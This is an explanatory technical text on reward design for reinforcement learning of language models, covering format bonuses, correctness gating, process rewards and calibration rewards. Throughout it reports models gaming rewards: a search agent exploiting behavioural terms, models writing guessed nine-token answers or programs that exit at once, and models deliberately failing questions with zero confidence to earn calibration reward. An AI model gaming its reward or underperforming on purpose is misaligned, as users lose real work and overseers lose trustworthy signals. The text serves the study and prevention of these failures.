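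Strict extraction already makes the correctness reward depend on format, because an answer that can't be extracted gets no reward. A separate format reward is useful when the policy breaks the format so often that few attempts get far enough to succeed. This happens in tool use, where one malformed call can make a long task fail.

*Infinity Synthetic Environments for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes Agent World Model, a set of 1,000 synthetic applications in which a model completes tasks by calling tools. The reward is 1 for a completed task, 0.1 for a partly completed one and 0 for a failed one. A program also checks the format at every step. The model must write out some reasoning, call a tool that exists and supply arguments that fit the tool's specification. It must also start by listing the available tools, and can list them only once. Any violation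 ends the attempt immediately with a reward of −1.

With the format check, errors soon fell to a low level, and the average attempt took about 27 percent less time. Without it, the error rate was still above 20 percent after 50 training steps, and task completion levelled off below 40 percent.

The check probably also did some harm. Wang and colleagues note that it penalises refusals, and they suspect this made the model more prone to hallucinate. On a benchmark category that tests for hallucination, the eight-billion-parameter model's score fell from 76.4 to 70.8, though the four-billion-parameter model's score barely changed and the 14-billion-parameter model's rose slightly. Format rules should therefore allow every acceptable kind of response, including declining to act.

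### When a small bonus counts in full

Designers often make the format bonus small, perhaps 0.1 when a correct answer earns 1, and expect correctness to dominate. With GRPO, correctness dominates only in groups that contain a correct answer.

Suppose a group has eight wrong responses, four of which are well formatted. With a bonus of 0.1, the mean reward is 0.05 and the standard deviation is 0.0535, so each well-formatted response has an advantage of 0.05/0.0535 = 0.935. With a bonus of 1, the mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.535, so the advantage is again 0.935. The next table adds a second group in which one of the four well-formatted responses is correct.

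| Group and response | Advantage, bonus of 0.1 | Advantage, bonus of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| None correct: well formatted | +0.935 | +0.935 |
| None correct: badly formatted | −0.935 | −0.935 |
| One correct: the correct answer | +2.45 | +1.85 |
| One correct: wrong but well formatted | −0.20 | +0.50 |
| One correct: badly formatted | −0.46 | −0.84 |

In the second group, the smaller bonus works as intended, since training suppresses well-formatted wrong answers, but less than badly formatted ones. In the first group, the size of the bonus makes no difference. Without division by the standard deviation, the size would matter in both groups, and the advantages in the first would be ±0.05 with the smaller bonus and ±0.5 with the larger.

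Groups of sampled answers to hard problems often contain no correct answer. In *VeriGate*, Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026) measured how often all of a 1.5-billion-parameter model's sampled answers to a prompt were wrong. Before training, this happened on 46 percent of prompts in MATH, a set of competition problems, and 83 percent in the harder DAPO-MATH. After one pass through the training data, the figures were still 40 and 78 percent.

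Verma describes the typical result, in which the format reward climbs to its maximum while accuracy stays near zero. The total reward rises, so the model appears to be learning. Accuracy can also rise just because formatting improves, if the base model had been losing credit for badly formatted correct answers.

A format bonus does limited damage if following the format is compatible with doing the task. Once every response in a group is well formatted, they all receive the same bonus, which cancels out. This probably explains why Agent World Model's check worked, since any solution requires a valid tool call, even though a penalty of 1 for bad formatting is equivalent under GRPO to a bonus of 1 for good formatting. The risk is greater when the policy can meet the format without doing the work, for instance by immediately putting a guess in the answer box. Gradient regularisation may help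 to prevent this fixation.

### A search agent with a rising score and falling accuracy

Verma's most detailed case is a four-billion-parameter model that answered questions using a search tool. Some questions needed two or three searches, because the answer to one search supplied the subject of the next. Verma first rewarded only F1, here the word overlap between the model's answer and the reference answer. The model could improve its F1 by guessing better without searching better, so Verma added four reward terms for its behaviour.

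| Term | Effect on the reward | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| F1 | Adds 0 to 1 | Overlap between the answer and the reference answer |
| Grounding | Adds | Overlap between the answer and the retrieved passages |
| Cost | Subtracts | Number of searches |
| Redundancy | Subtracts | Similarity between search queries |
| Action validity | Subtracts | Malformed tool calls |

The reward was a weighted sum, so each term counted whether or not the answer was right. An agent that ran one valid search and copied a wrong answer from the results would score well on grounding and receive almost no penalties.

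At step 500, the agent's answers exactly matched the reference on about 26.8 percent of held-out questions. By step 1,000, its training score had risen to about 0.50, but exact match had fallen to 19.9 percent. Grounding was about 88 percent. The agent was making only about one search per question, which kept its penalties low but was not enough for the harder questions.

Around step 1,302, the responses ran into the length limit and training collapsed. Verma doubled the limit, but training collapsed again at step 1,416, so the limit was probably not the cause. Verma also argues that changing the weights would only have led the model to exploit a different combination of the behavioural terms, because some combination would still have offered reward that was easier to earn than the reward for a correct answer.

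### Gating the bonus on correctness

Verma's solution was to multiply the behavioural terms by a gate that opens as the answer improves:

R = F1 + F1 · σ(F1) · B

Here B is the weighted sum of the four behavioural terms, with the penalties counted as negative, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The gate F1 · σ(F1) is 0 for a completely wrong answer, 0.31 when F1 is 0.5 and 0.73 when F1 is 1. A simpler hard gate awards B only when the answer is fully correct. The table compares the designs for a response with a behavioural bonus of B = 0.5 and one with none.

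| Response | Added bonus | Hard gate | Graded gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, with bonus | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.37 |
| Correct, no bonus | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Half right, with bonus | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.66 |
| Half right, no bonus | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Wrong, with bonus | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong, no bonus | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When the bonus is added to the reward for correctness, a half-right answer with good behaviour gets the same reward as a correct answer without it. Both gates prevent this tie and give no reward for a wrong answer. The graded gate still gives some reward for good behaviour on questions the policy has only partly solved.

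The gate also shrinks the penalties, so a wrong answer after twenty searches earns the same as a wrong answer after one. The penalties on correct answers have to stay fairly small, because a perfect answer earns less than a wrong one if B falls below −1/0.73, or about −1.37.

Verma reports that the hacking stopped with the gate in place, and tested the design by changing one part at a time.

| Change to the design | Result |
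|---|---|
| F1 only | Excessive searching, then collapse; stopped at about step 600 |
| All five terms, no gate | Training survived, but results declined |
| A constant gate | The worst of these four variants, according to Verma |
| No Clip-Cov, a method for keeping the policy's outputs varied | Unstable training and worse results on multi-search questions |

The ungated version got worse without collapsing, so the gate seems to have done more to improve what the policy learned than to prevent collapse. The result for F1 alone shows that removing every extra term can fail too. Verma's explanation is that several different rewards rarely stop providing a signal at the same time. The tests of individual terms are unfinished. The run without grounding ran out of memory at about step 618, Verma paused the one without the cost term at about step 250, and the one without the redundancy term had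 not started.

This evidence comes from one practitioner's work on one project, and the measurements are uncertain. Two evaluations of the same later model, each with 500 questions per dataset, gave average exact-match scores of 30.8 and 23.1 percent, and Verma has not been able to explain the difference. That gap is larger than the fall from 26.8 to 19.9 percent in the original case.

### Two ways a gate can fail

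If a gate rewards behaviour only when the answer is correct, a policy that gets almost every answer wrong receives almost no signal from either the behavioural terms or correctness. Verma suggests fine-tuning on worked examples first, giving partial credit for answers, or starting with easier tasks.

Some reward terms can also apply without the gate. For web agents, Verma would penalise invalid tool calls, unsafe actions and repeated loops even when the task fails. Rewards for progress would depend on a check of the application's state, such as whether a form contains the right values, because a reward for filling in fields could teach the agent to fill them in repeatedly. Verma would gate only bonuses for efficiency and similar qualities, granting them once the agent had succeeded or made verified progress. Agent World Model's ungated format check fits this scheme.

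The other weakness of a gate is that it depends on the verifier. If the verifier accepts a wrong answer, the hack earns both the correctness reward and the bonus. Hacks may earn the bonus more often than legitimate solutions do, since a lookup table or a guessed answer is usually short.

Suppose a group has two honest solutions that are too long for a brevity bonus, two short hacks that the verifier accepts, and four failures. With correctness as the only reward, all four accepted responses have an advantage of 0.935. With a gated bonus of 0.5, each hack receives a reward of 1.5 and each honest solution receives 1. The mean is then 0.625 and the standard deviation is 0.694, so each hack has an advantage of 1.26, more than twice the 0.54 of each honest solution. Developers should therefore audit the verifier before adding a gated bonus, and check whether known hacks would qualify for it.

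### Length terms and combined rewards

Verma's case suggests that adding rewards together can make a policy drift from its main task. Li and colleagues tested this in controlled runs for *Multi-Reward Hacking* (October 2026). In one experiment, they trained Qwen3-4B on maths problems, with a reward for correctness and a bonus for answers under 200 tokens. Some correct solutions were that short, so the two rewards did not conflict directly. The second column below is the share of held-out problems the model solved in at least one of four attempts.

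| Reward | Problems solved | Average length in tokens | Responses both correct and short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 63.4% | 310 | 11.8% |
| Correctness and brevity, weighted equally | 22.0% | 9 | 20.7% |
| Correctness 0.9, brevity 0.1 | 21.3% | 9 | 20.0% |
| Reward only if both correct and short | 21.9% | 9 | 20.5% |
| Brevity bonus gated on correctness | 58.1% | 175 | 33.2% |

With the additive rewards, the model stopped working through the problems and wrote only a guessed answer. Compared with rewarding correctness alone, the gated bonus shortened responses by 44 percent and lowered the share of problems solved by 5.3 percentage points. On a 1.7-billion-parameter model, the reductions were 33 percent and 2.8 points.

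The fourth row is surprising because that scheme never rewards a wrong answer. But it also gives no reward for a long correct answer, so on a problem that needs a long solution, only a lucky guess can get any reward. Only correct answers should get the bonus, but they should still get the correctness reward when they don't qualify for it.

Li and colleagues explain the drift with a simplified policy that chooses between doing nothing useful, going for the bonus, and attempting the task. Going for the bonus always earns it, while an attempt only sometimes succeeds, so going for the bonus earns more on average if the two rewards have equal weight. They prove that, with equal weights, the average GRPO update moves the policy to the bonus from any starting point, provided that attempts sometimes fail and that going for the bonus sometimes misses the correct answer.

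Making the bonus smaller has limited benefit. Without division by the standard deviation, the bonus is safe only if its ratio to the correctness reward is lower than the probability that an attempt succeeds. For the case with division, Li and colleagues calculated the safe limits numerically for groups of eight, assuming that no response can earn both rewards.

| Chance that an attempt succeeds | Safe limit without division | With division, policy starts with mostly attempts | With division, policy starts with mostly bonus-seeking |
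|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.9 | 1 | 1 |
| 70% | 0.7 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 0.52 | 0.29 |
| 30% | 0.3 | 0.21 | None found |

"None found" means that the policy learned to optimise for the bonus even when it was worth a thousandth of the correctness reward. The cause is the same as with the format bonus. On hard problems, many groups contain no correct answer, so the bonus gets its full advantage. Training sets usually mix easy and hard problems, so no single weight is safe for all of them.

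The experiments also found no reliable weight. In a second maths task, the model earned a bonus whenever its final answer was negative, although only about 5 percent of the correct answers were negative. A weight of 0.1 for the bonus and 0.9 for correctness barely hurt Qwen3-4B, which solved 61.6 percent of problems. With the same weights, the 1.7-billion-parameter model gave negative answers 99.9 percent of the time and solved 4 percent of problems. Higher bonus weights changed only how soon this happened in the smaller model.

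Normalising each reward separately before adding them did not solve the problem either. It puts an easy bonus and a hard task on the same scale. In the brevity experiment, Qwen3-4B again wrote nine-token answers and solved 21.7 percent of problems. Verma tried a similar method on the search agent, and it also did worse than gating.

The same drift appeared in programming, where Li and colleagues tested a bonus for programs that finished within 60 milliseconds. Qwen3-4B solved 59.3 percent of problems when rewarded for correctness alone, 35.0 percent with the added bonus and 59.5 percent with the gated bonus. The gated bonus also cut the average running time from 486 to 434 milliseconds. When the limit was 3 milliseconds, which no correct program could meet, the model trained with the added bonus learned to write programs that exited immediately, and its solve rate fell to 10.8 percent.

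If all eight responses to a prompt are correct and four are short, the rewards take only two values, so the gated brevity bonus gives the short ones an advantage of 0.935 however small its weight is. On problems the policy reliably solves, all of the training signal then favours shorter answers, which may be part of why the bonus reduced accuracy somewhat. A limit closer to the length of good solutions would probably reduce it less, since the 200-token limit was well below the 310-token average of the model trained on correctness alone.

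Li and colleagues also propose a test for rewards that are easy to exploit. They train a separate copy of the model on each reward for 300 steps, then measure how far each copy has moved from the original, in KL divergence per token. In all eight comparisons, the copy trained on the bonus moved between 2.8 and 23 times as far as the copy trained on correctness. Developers usually know which reward is the main one, but a short run on a proposed bonus would show them what the policy does to earn it. A reward that moves the model only a little may still be unsafe, because it can favour bad behaviour that the model already shows.

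### Scores for intermediate steps

A process reward model scores each reasoning step, so training can credit good steps separately and still has a signal when every answer in a group is wrong. But the reward model is learned, so a policy can find steps that score highly without leading to the right answer.

Agrawal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models on maths problems, using the product of the step scores as the only reward. The smaller model's step scores rose quickly, but its accuracy hardly improved. It finished at 31.2 percent on grade-school maths, compared with 71.1 percent after ordinary GRPO. Its responses often had neatly numbered, plausible steps but a wrong final answer. The seven-billion-parameter model was barely affected, scoring 92.0 percent compared with 92.3 percent after ordinary GRPO.

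Their alternative, VeriGate, uses the step scores only when every answer in the group is wrong. If the group has both right and wrong answers, training uses the verifier's rewards as usual. In an all-wrong group, step j of response i gets the sum of its own score and those of all later steps:

cᵢⱼ = rᵢⱼ + rᵢ,ⱼ₊₁ + … + rᵢ,S

where S is the number of steps in that response. Subtracting the group's average c and dividing by its standard deviation gives each step its own advantage. Early steps thus get credit for good steps that follow.

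Most of the protection comes from using step scores only for groups in which every answer is wrong. When the researchers used the product of step scores only for these groups, the smaller model's accuracy on grade-school maths recovered from 31.2 to 71.0 percent. The full method reached 72.1 percent, but only 67.7 percent when it used step scores for every group.

The abstract reports improvements of about 20 and 12 percent in average accuracy for the two model sizes, but these figures are averages of relative gains. Average accuracy over the six benchmarks rose by about 3.0 percentage points for the smaller model and 1.6 for the larger one. More than two-thirds of the smaller model's gain came from one benchmark, AMC, where its accuracy rose from 15.1 to 27.7 percent.

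Verma rewards good behaviour only when the answer is right, while VeriGate rewards good-looking steps only when every answer in a group is wrong. Both keep the secondary reward from outweighing a correct answer in the same group. However, VeriGate depends on the process reward model for the hardest problems, where Agrawal and colleagues found that model's scores to be least reliable.

A second process reward model can help detect this kind of overoptimisation. On hard problems, responses from the model trained on the product of step scores averaged 0.51 on the process reward model used in training but 0.03 on a different one. VeriGate's responses averaged 0.20 on the first and 0.14 on the second. Under 2 percent of either model's answers were correct, so VeriGate's more consistent scores did not yet mean that it solved more problems.

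Agrawal and colleagues prove that VeriGate's advantages don't change if every c in a group rises by the same amount or is multiplied by the same positive number. This does not rule out padding. If every step scores 0.5, the first step has a c of 2 in a four-step response but only 1 in a two-step response. Training would then favour the longer response even though its steps are no better, so anyone using this method should track the number of steps as well as their scores.

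### Potential-based shaping

There is one kind of shaping reward that provably leaves the best policy unchanged. In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell considered extra rewards of the form

F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where action a takes the system from state s to state s′, γ is the discount applied to later rewards, and the potential Φ is any function that assigns a number to each state. They proved that adding such a reward never changes which policies are optimal. They also proved a converse. For any extra reward that doesn't have this form, there is some environment and some original reward for which every policy that is optimal with the extra reward is suboptimal without it.

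The theorem works because the agent loses any points it gained by moving to a better state when it leaves that state. With γ = 1, a potential-based reward would have given the circling boat in CoastRunners a total of zero for any loop that returned the game to the same state.

When a language model writes a response, the state is the prompt plus everything written so far. Suppose Φ estimates the chance of success and is set to zero once the response is finished. If γ is 1, the extra rewards over a response with T steps add up to

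[Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + [0 − Φ(s_(T−1))] = −Φ(s₀)

When the extra rewards are summed, every intermediate term cancels, and s₀ is the prompt. Suppose the prompt has a potential of 0.4 and the potential drops to 0 when a response ends. One response moves to 0.6, then to 0.3, and ends, for extra rewards of +0.2, −0.3 and −0.3, which total −0.4. Another moves to 0.9 and ends, for +0.5 and −0.9, which also total −0.4.

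When each response gets one total reward, potential-based shaping therefore adds the same −Φ(s₀) to every response to a prompt. GRPO cancels this term by subtracting the group's mean, so the shaping is safe but has no effect. Any format, length or step bonus that does change GRPO's advantages must add different amounts to different responses to the same prompt. Such a bonus is not potential-based, so the theorem does not guarantee that it preserves the optimal policy.

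A common mistake is not resetting the potential Φ to zero at the end of the response. If Φ is 1 for a response with a boxed answer and is still 1 at the end, the shaping rewards for that response sum to 1 − Φ(s₀), which is an ordinary format bonus.

Potential-based shaping can still be useful if the trainer computes each step's advantage from the rewards that follow it. The shaping rewards from state s onwards add up to −Φ(s), which depends only on the state before the next step. Subtracting Φ(s) leaves the average update unchanged if the trainer doesn't rescale the advantages, and it can make the updates less noisy if Φ estimates the chance of success well.

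## Rewarding calibrated confidence

Developers may want a model to state how likely its answer is to be right, so that users know when to check it. A right-or-wrong reward already favours guessing over abstaining. It also doesn't depend on the model's stated confidence, so the model loses no reward by sounding certain about a guess.

In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) used a right-or-wrong reward to train Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, a set of questions that each require facts from two paragraphs. They then asked the model for its confidence in each answer. The model was right 63 percent of the time, but nearly all its stated confidences were between 90 and 100 percent.

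The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error. Answers are grouped into bins by stated confidence, and the error is the average gap between mean confidence and accuracy in each bin, weighted by the number of answers. The trained model was right 63 percent of the time and its error was 0.37, the same as if it had claimed certainty every time. The untrained model's error on the same questions was 0.53, and training reduced it only by raising accuracy from about 40 percent. On six other datasets, where accuracy hardly changed, the error rose from 0.40 to 0.46.

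A low calibration error does not make confidence informative. A model that is right 60 percent of the time and always gives 60 percent as its confidence has an error of zero, but its confidence doesn't help distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. AUROC measures how well confidence separates the two. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half, so 0.5 means that confidence carries no information.

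### Proper scoring rules

A scoring rule assigns a score to a stated probability once the outcome is known. It is proper if stating the true probability gives the best average score. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated confidence q and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the true chance of being right is p, the average Brier score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

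Lower scores are better, and only the first term depends on q, so the best report is q = p. If p is 0.6, reporting 60 percent gives an average score of 0.24, compared with 0.40 for reporting 100 percent.

Some penalties that look sensible are not proper. If a model is right 60 percent of the time and the penalty is the absolute difference between confidence and outcome, rather than the squared difference, reporting 60 percent confidence gives an average penalty of 0.48, while reporting 100 percent gives only 0.40. Training with that penalty would therefore teach the model to exaggerate its confidence.

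### When failing on purpose pays

With a proper scoring rule, a model maximises its expected reward for a given answer by reporting its true confidence, but the model also chooses the answer. If the reward is only the negative Brier score, a model whose best answer has a 60 percent chance of being right can expect −0.24 by giving that answer and reporting 60 percent confidence. It can get 0, the highest possible reward, by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and reporting zero confidence.

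Damani and colleagues' solution is Reinforcement Learning with Calibration Rewards (RLCR), which adds the usual correctness reward:

R = z − (q − z)²

where z is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. An honest attempt now earns p − p(1 − p) = p² on average, or 0.36 in the example. Deliberate failure still earns 0, so trying is always better if there is any chance of success, and a better answer always earns more than a worse one.

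If the Brier term has weight k instead of 1, an honest attempt earns p − kp(1 − p), which is positive only when p is above (k − 1)/k. When k = 2, the model earns more by deliberately failing any question it has less than a 50 percent chance of answering correctly.

| Chance of being right | Brier only | Correctness plus Brier (RLCR) | Correctness plus doubled Brier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | −0.16 | 0.04 | −0.12 |
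| 40% | −0.24 | 0.16 | −0.08 |
| 60% | −0.24 | 0.36 | 0.12 |
| 80% | −0.16 | 0.64 | 0.48 |

The table shows the average reward for an honest attempt, and any negative entry is a case where giving up earns more.

The logarithmic score, another common proper rule, has this problem at its ordinary weight. It gives ln q for a right answer and ln(1 − q) for a wrong one, so its penalties are unbounded. With a correctness reward of 1 added, an honest attempt with a 60 percent chance of success has an average reward of −0.07. The average becomes positive only when the chance of success is above about 65 percent.

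Damani and colleagues confirmed this on a toy task in which the model saw up to five random draws from five options and had to predict the next one. It could also answer −1, which was always wrong. With the logarithmic score, the model answered −1 with zero confidence nearly every time, so its accuracy was 0 and its calibration was perfect. With the Brier score, it was right 34.4 percent of the time. But the logarithmic version did not collapse on HotpotQA, where it reached 59.5 percent accuracy, compared with 62.1 percent for RLCR.

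RLCR gives the Brier term the largest weight that is safe, which is a drawback on hard questions. At a stated confidence of q, the reward for a right answer is only 2q higher than for a wrong one. At 5 percent confidence the difference is 0.10, compared with 1 under a plain correctness reward, so rare successes that the model rated as unlikely get little reinforcement. Halving the Brier term raises the difference to 0.55 and still rewards honesty, so a smaller weight may be worth trying when most answers are wrong at the start.

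### RLCR's results

Damani and colleagues had the model write its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of what might be wrong with it, and a confidence between 0 and 1. They trained with GRPO, without a KL penalty and without dividing by the standard deviation. One set of runs used 20,000 HotpotQA questions, each with eight paragraphs, with none, one or both of the relevant paragraphs removed. Another set used 15,000 maths problems. The researchers kept only problems with numerical answers because verifier errors could make training unstable.

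| Training data and test | Accuracy, correctness only | Accuracy, RLCR | Calibration error, correctness only | Calibration error, RLCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, same task | 63.0% | 62.1% | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| HotpotQA, six other datasets | 53.9% | 56.2% | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| Maths, same task | 72.9% | 72.7% | 0.26 | 0.10 |
| Maths, five other datasets | 52.5% | 50.9% | 0.49 | 0.25 |

RLCR greatly improved calibration with almost no loss of accuracy, but its average calibration error of 0.21 on unfamiliar tasks is still large. The averages also cover a lot of variation between datasets. On CommonsenseQA, where every method was right about 90 percent of the time, the model trained only on correctness looked well calibrated only because it gave confidence scores of 85 to 100 percent on every question.

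The researchers also trained a second seven-billion-parameter model to predict whether the first one's answers were right. On maths, the second model matched RLCR's calibration error and was better at telling right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.78 compared with 0.67. RLCR did better on the other datasets, and it doesn't require a second model at test time.

Most of the improvement came from the reward. Prompting the correctness-trained model to analyse its uncertainty reduced its calibration error on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34. When the RLCR model skipped the analysis, its error rose from 0.03 to 0.09, but its responses were less than half as long. Developers who need short responses could reasonably accept the higher error.

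Another way to protect accuracy is to withhold the calibration reward from the answer tokens. Damani and colleagues took the correctness-trained model and first trained it further on the Brier score alone. Accuracy fell to zero, as the theory predicts, and the model gave empty or trivial answers with zero confidence. They then applied the same reward only to the tokens containing the analysis and the confidence. Accuracy held at 62.0 percent and the calibration error was 0.08, a somewhat weaker result than RLCR's.

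A model's confidence can be checked for consistency even without labels. If several sampled answers to a question exclude one another, the model's confidences in them should add up to no more than 1. RLCR's totals were close to 1 on HotpotQA but exceeded 1 on other datasets, where the model was still sometimes confident in contradictory answers.

### Conditions for a safe confidence reward

Tan and colleagues worked out which confidence rewards are safe in general. Let f(c) be the reward for a right answer given with confidence c, and g(c) the reward for a wrong one. For honesty to be the best report, the average reward pf(c) + (1 − p)g(c) must peak at c = p. Setting its derivative there to zero gives a fixed relation between the two functions:

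g′(c) = −f′(c) · c/(1 − c)

The function f must also never fall as confidence rises. These two requirements make the score proper. The third requirement prevents deliberate failure. As confidence approaches zero, a right answer must earn at least as much as a wrong one, so f(0) ≥ g(0).

Tan and colleagues prove that a reward meets all three conditions exactly when honest reporting maximises the expected reward and a higher chance of success never lowers it. If f′ is also positive everywhere, no other report does as well as the honest one. The plain correctness reward meets the weaker version, since it is never higher for failure than for success, but it is the same whatever confidence the model states.

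At zero confidence, RLCR gives 0 for both right and wrong answers, so it just meets the third condition. With the Brier term doubled, a right answer gets 1 − 2 = −1 and a wrong one gets 0, so it fails. The Brier score alone fails in the same way.

The conditions can be understood through the abstention rule from Kalai and colleagues, which subtracts t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer so that answering has a positive expected reward only above a confidence of t. If t is drawn at random, and a stated confidence of c counts as a decision to answer whenever t is below c, the model does best by stating its true confidence. If the probability density of t is 2(1 − t), the average reward is exactly RLCR's. At c = 0.6, for example, a right answer gets 0.84 and a wrong one −0.36. Training with a single threshold teaches the model much less. Damani and colleagues tried a reward of 0.5 for abstaining, 1 for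 a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. When they told the trained model never to abstain, its calibration error on HotpotQA was 0.31.

### Selective failure on HotpotQA

Tan and colleagues tested these predictions by training Qwen2.5-3B for 500 steps on their modified version of HotpotQA. Questions were easy if both relevant paragraphs were present, medium if one was missing and hard if both were missing.

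| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% | 42.0% |
| Brier only | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Correctness plus doubled Brier | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% | 28.6% |
| Correctness plus logarithmic score | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% | 9.5% |
| Correctness plus Brier (RLCR) | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% | 41.7% |

Relative to the correctness-only run, accuracy with the doubled Brier term fell by 16 percent on easy questions, 45 percent on medium ones and 54 percent on hard ones. The model had learned to give up selectively, sometimes answering "Unknown" with zero confidence. This could be difficult to notice in a run where overall accuracy was still rising.

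Calibration measures improved, so they would not have revealed the problem. The model trained with the doubled term had a calibration error of 0.041 and an AUROC of 0.89, compared with 0.064 and 0.75 for RLCR. A model can very easily assign the right confidence to an answer that is certain to be wrong. Developers should therefore compare the model's accuracy with that of a run rewarded only for correctness, separately for easy and hard questions.

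Deliberate failure did not appear everywhere the theory allows it. On BigMath, the doubled term did no harm even on the hardest third of questions, where accuracy was about 32 percent. On DeepMath-103K, a more difficult maths dataset, the term reduced accuracy to almost zero. The theory covers which behaviour earns the most reward, but a model may not learn that behaviour in the available training steps.

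For the same reason, a safe reward can still train a model badly. One of the rewards that Tan and colleagues proved safe gives c for a right answer and c + ln(1 − c) for a wrong one. It penalises overconfidence more than underconfidence, and it worked about as well as RLCR on BigMath. On DeepMath-103K, the same small model reached 26.4 percent accuracy with it, compared with 40.6 percent with RLCR and 42.4 percent with a reward for correctness alone.

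A lower weight and a minimum confidence can make the logarithmic score safe. Tan and colleagues converted the stated confidence, an integer from 0 to 100, into a probability of at least 1/202 and multiplied the logarithmic term by 1/ln 202, or about 0.19. Accuracy on the modified HotpotQA was then 41.9 percent, with no sign of deliberate failure.

### How dividing by the standard deviation distorts the score

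Even a proper score can produce overconfidence if the trainer rescales it. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (Bereket and Leskovec, 2025) studied models that predict the probability of an uncertain event, such as the result of an experiment. The reward was the logarithmic score, and every prediction in a GRPO group was scored against the same observed outcome.

The first experiment used a minimal model that output a probability from 1 to 99 percent for questions in 20 categories, each with its own true rate. Standard GRPO pushed the predictions to 99 percent for categories with a true rate above one half and to 1 percent for those below it. The calibration error was 0.239, compared with 0.002 when the researchers left out the division by the standard deviation.

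They found the same effect with Qwen3-4B, which they trained to predict whether disrupting a gene would strongly affect a cell. The calibration error was 0.292 with division by the group's standard deviation and 0.036 without it. With PPO, which doesn't use this division, it was 0.038. Accuracy was almost the same in every case (67 or 68 percent), because it depends only on which side of 50 percent a prediction falls.

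The cause is easiest to see with the Brier score. Suppose an event happens 80 percent of the time, and a group of eight predictions has four of 80 percent and four of 90 percent.

| | Event happens (80%) | Event does not happen (20%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for saying 80% | −0.04 | −0.64 | −0.16 |
| Reward for saying 90% | −0.01 | −0.81 | −0.17 |
| Advantage of saying 90%, without division | +0.015 | −0.085 | −0.005 |
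| Advantage of saying 90%, with division | +0.94 | −0.94 | +0.56 |

The calibrated prediction receives a slightly higher average reward, because the overconfident one loses a lot when the event doesn't happen. Dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards makes each frequent small gain count as much as each rare large loss, so training reinforces the overconfident prediction. As the policy becomes more overconfident, rewards after a surprising outcome spread further apart, and the division shrinks those losses even more.

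In question answering, the distortion is probably smaller when a group contains both right and wrong answers, because differences in correctness then account for much of the standard deviation. The distortion applies in full when all the responses give the same answer. Damani and colleagues and Tan and colleagues both left out the division by the standard deviation, and anyone rewarding confidence with GRPO should do the same.

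### Models that state only a few confidence values

Reinforcement learning can reward only the confidences that a model states. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) examined three open models before any such training. All three mostly used a few high values, even for wrong answers, and fewer than 5 percent of responses stated a confidence below 0.5.

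This slows learning because the average update for a confidence value is proportional to how often the model states it. Let πᵢ be the probability of stating the value cᵢ, uᵢ its expected calibration reward and J the average over all values. The gradient for that value's logit, the number that sets its probability before normalisation, is

πᵢ(uᵢ − J)

Suppose a model answers some type of question correctly 30 percent of the time, and states its confidence as either 95 percent or 30 percent. Stating the accurate figure, 30 percent, earns 0.42 more reward on average. The gradient towards stating it is 0.106 if the model already does so in half its answers, but only 0.004 if it does so in one answer in a hundred.

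When Wang, Luo and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with RLCR, the calibration error fell but AUROC did not improve. The model had shifted between a few confidence values it used often to get the average about right, without learning which answers were more likely to be correct. Its accuracy was 39.1 percent lower on MinervaMath than on the easier Math500, but its average confidence was only 9.7 percent lower.

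Their remedy, CalibSFT, is a round of supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning. They sample 50 responses per question from the starting model and give each a target confidence halfway between the question's success rate and that response's own correctness. On a question solved 60 percent of the time, right responses get a target of 0.8 and wrong ones 0.3, so the average target is still 0.6. Since 61 percent of the targets would otherwise be exactly 0 or 1, they select equal numbers of responses for every target value. The model learns the target confidence from all the selected responses, but reasoning and answers only from the correct ones.

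| | RLCR | CalibSFT, then RLCR |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration error, maths | 0.145 | 0.086 |
| Calibration error, other tasks | 0.312 | 0.182 |
| AUROC, maths | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| AUROC, other tasks | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| Accuracy, maths | 65.3% | 67.2% |
| Accuracy, other tasks | 44.0% | 45.7% |

CalibSFT also reduced calibration error with the four other confidence-training methods tested. Fine-tuning alone, however, lowered AUROC on the other tasks from 0.66 to 0.61. Wang and colleagues describe a version of GRPO that divides by the standard deviation, so some of the overconfidence in their RLCR runs may have come from this division rather than the starting distribution.

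Extra fine-tuning can lower accuracy. Before one of their maths runs, Damani and colleagues fine-tuned the model on 500 examples with uncertainty analyses written by DeepSeek-R1. This reduced the calibration error on other tasks from 0.25 to 0.18, but accuracy on those tasks fell from 50.9 to 43.8 percent. The model often reached the right answer in its reasoning and then put an unrelated number in the answer field. Adding one line to the prompt telling it not to do this brought accuracy back up to 49.8 percent.

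Before training, developers can plot the confidences in a few hundred sampled responses to check whether they fall in a narrow range. If nearly all of them are above 0.8, the calibration reward will have few lower-confidence responses to reinforce.

### Confidence in being accepted

In all of these rewards, z is the verifier's verdict. The model therefore learns to predict whether the verifier will accept its answer, which is different from whether the answer is right. If an answer is right 90 percent of the time but the verifier rejects 14 percent of right answers because of their format, the stated confidence that maximises expected reward is about 77 percent. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that verifier errors can affect the confidence a model learns.

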